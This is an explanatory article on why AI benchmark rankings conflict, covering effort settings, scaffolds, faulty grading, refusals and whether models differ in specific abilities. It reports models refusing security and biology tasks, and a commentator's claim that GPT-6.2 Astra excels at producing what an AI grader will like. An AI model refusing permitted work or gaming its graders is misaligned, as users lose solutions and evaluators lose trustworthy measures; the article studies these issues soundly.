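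Effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it answers, can matter even more than the scaffold. On the Artificial Analysis index, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 at its best and 35 at low effort, about the same as Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 at maximum effort (36), but low effort cuts Opus's cost per task from $10.04 to $0.98.

The ranking therefore depends on the budget. GPT-6.1 Sol at maximum effort scores 55 for $1.27 a task. Opus scores 3 points higher than Sol if spending is unlimited, but about 20 points lower if the budget is little more than a dollar per task. Fable 5.2 scored 65, but it took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task, according to O'Shei.

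Evaluators can't always hold effort constant. Epoch AI notes in its description of Terminal-Bench that some scaffolds set or adjust effort in ways that outsiders can't see or correct. Epoch's own leaderboard lists only the best combination of model and scaffold. The comparisons in developers' launch charts can be even less equal. MindStudio, a software company, points out that OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on an interactive reasoning test with scores from older models run under less favourable conditions. Astra used an adapter that preserves a model's reasoning from one step to the next.

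Reasoning effort explains little of why benchmarks rank Opus and Kimi differently. Opus won on FrontierCode, where Artificial Analysis tested it at maximum effort. Too much reasoning can lower scores on Terminal-Bench, because some models reach their output limit. Claude Sonnet 5 had this problem, and used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. There is no sign that Opus 5.5 has the same problem.

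### Faulty grading and refusals

Faults in coding tests can easily shift a score by several points. Terminal-Bench 4.0 fixed 19 tasks, correcting instructions, working environments and the programs that check results. It removed eight more, two of them because solutions had become public. It also raised the time limit for every task to eight hours so that slow models would rarely run out of time. Most of the remaining errors came from models that refused a task or exceeded their output limit.

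Refusals alone could put Kimi ahead. Terminal-Bench includes security tasks, and safety filters on some American models block such work. If Opus refused three of the 66 tasks and Kimi solved them, Opus would lose 4.5 points, which is more than the smallest lead Kimi could have. Whether this counts as a fault depends on the purpose of the test, because a refusal leaves the user without a solution but doesn't show that the model lacks the ability.

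Kan and colleagues suspect that Google's Gemini 4 Neon leads on GDPx's biology tasks because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refuse more of them. They published a second leaderboard that leaves out biology, cybersecurity and alignment, and they consider either version defensible. The second version also gives partial credit in law and finance, where the first gives credit only for complete solutions. Because the tasks and the scoring both differ, comparing the two versions doesn't show how much refusals lowered any model's score.

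Terminal-Bench 4.1 keeps the 66 tasks from 4.0 and changes only the checking programs. Under the benchmark's numbering system, this kind of update means evaluators can regrade old runs without repeating them. If Kimi and Opus changed places between the two versions on the same runs, the change in grading would be the only possible cause.

Faulty grading is a much less plausible explanation for FrontierCode. Opus's 18-point lead on 132 tasks amounts to about 24 tasks, so grading errors would have to favour Opus by that many. The benchmark's language-model judge may be biased towards one model, but anyone who rechecks a sample should be able to see a bias that large.

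### Whether the models have different abilities

The two coding benchmarks score solutions differently. Terminal-Bench accepts any solution that passes its tests, but FrontierCode gives zero to working code that a maintainer would reject. Kimi might be better at completing tasks than at writing code that maintainers would accept.

Cognition could check this by looking at the two parts of its rubric separately. If Kimi passes the functional tests about as often as Opus but fails more of the quality and scope criteria, the models differ in a specific skill. If Kimi fails the functional tests more often, the difference is more basic and harder to reconcile with its success on Terminal-Bench. Kimi's result on Terminal-Bench-Science suggests the second possibility, because it was 25 points behind on a benchmark that also requires only that the tests pass.

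Chance, perhaps combined with refusals, is enough to explain why Kimi beat Opus on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Kimi's large deficit on FrontierCode is more likely to be real. It is unclear why Kimi is close to Opus on Terminal-Bench 4.0 when it is so far behind on FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science. Practice and a special skill at this kind of task are both possible explanations.

Comparisons that use several tests of each kind give better evidence of specific abilities. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits Epoch AI's index by subject. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics, then a record. It led Fable 5.1 in the overall index by 166 to 164, but trailed it in software engineering by 164 to 167. The software gap is small, and some developers may have tuned their models more than others for a whole subject, as well as for a single test.

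Argon and Astra show a similar pattern across two evaluators, Artificial Analysis and Vals AI. Argon leads AutomationBench-AA, a test of business workflows, and Vals AI ranks it first on a finance test, ahead of another Google model. Astra is stronger in science, which makes up a quarter of the Artificial Analysis index, whereas Vals AI focuses on work in areas such as finance and software. If the models' strengths are real, each index could be accurate for the work it covers. Artificial Analysis also ran Argon at high effort and Astra at maximum, so the settings may explain part of the difference.

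### One general ability or several

Moritz Hardt's group attributes most of the disagreement to unequal preparation. Its train-before-test experiment supports this explanation for small models of very different sizes, but much less for models with similar performance, such as the leading models.

Others think the differences are real. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks, whose results software or an answer key can check, and on open-ended ones. In their October results, Hong and colleagues similarly found that models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that needs judgement. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that Fable 5.2 is close to a human expert at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but well behind in parts of many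 of them. He adds that the gaps are harder to describe because they no longer consist of simple errors. They are presumably harder to test for as well.

Opinions differ most on GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that it solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted, and that it is very good at producing what an AI grader will like. That would fit its tie on benchmarks and its 17-point deficit under human graders. Kan and colleagues reply to such complaints that Astra is one of the two most capable models, and that users are mostly reacting to how unpleasant it is to work with. But unpleasantness doesn't explain a mistake like the failed experiment with the token limit, though that one came from Astra's predecessor.

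Kan and colleagues blame Astra's unpleasantness on very heavy reinforcement learning combined with poor examples for it to imitate. This explanation brings the two sides closer than they look, because both can accept that training on verifiable tasks made Astra better at those tasks than at open-ended work. They disagree about how much a modest amount of practice at open-ended work would help. It should remove most of Astra's deficit if the model already has the general ability and only lacks practice, but leave most of it if judgement is a separate ability that its training neglected.

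### Observations that would decide between them

An evaluator would first run each model several times in one scaffold and with the same budget, to check whether the difference is only noise, and then repeat the whole comparison in a second scaffold. The number of tasks matters more than the number of runs. A benchmark would need about 1,000 tasks to confirm a 3-point lead at scores of around 65%, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the models' results, and Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66.

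New tasks would show whether a model is good at a type of work or only at one published test. Independent teams could each write a set of command-line tasks and a set of tasks that require mergeable code. If the two types of work depend on different abilities, Kimi should again do relatively well on all the command-line sets and badly on all the others. If it did well only on the published Terminal-Bench tasks, practice or memory would be the better explanation. If its rank varied among sets of the same type, the original reversal was probably due to chance.

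Experts could also regrade solutions that automatic graders have passed. If they rejected far more of GPT-6.2 Astra's solutions than of Fable 5.2's, the grading would partly explain the tie on the index. If they rejected both models' solutions at the same rate, Astra would be as good as Fable at that kind of task, and its deficit at Epoch AI would have to come from work that the benchmarks don't cover.

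Preparing both models equally is the most direct test and the hardest to arrange. OpenAI and Anthropic would each have to train a copy of their model on the same collection of open-ended tasks with expert feedback. Graders who didn't know which model had produced which answers would then mark both copies on new tasks. If the gap fell from 17 points to 2 or 3, that would support Hardt's group. If it stayed near 17, that would support those who see separate abilities. The training would have to be extensive, since too little would leave the gap in place whichever side was right.
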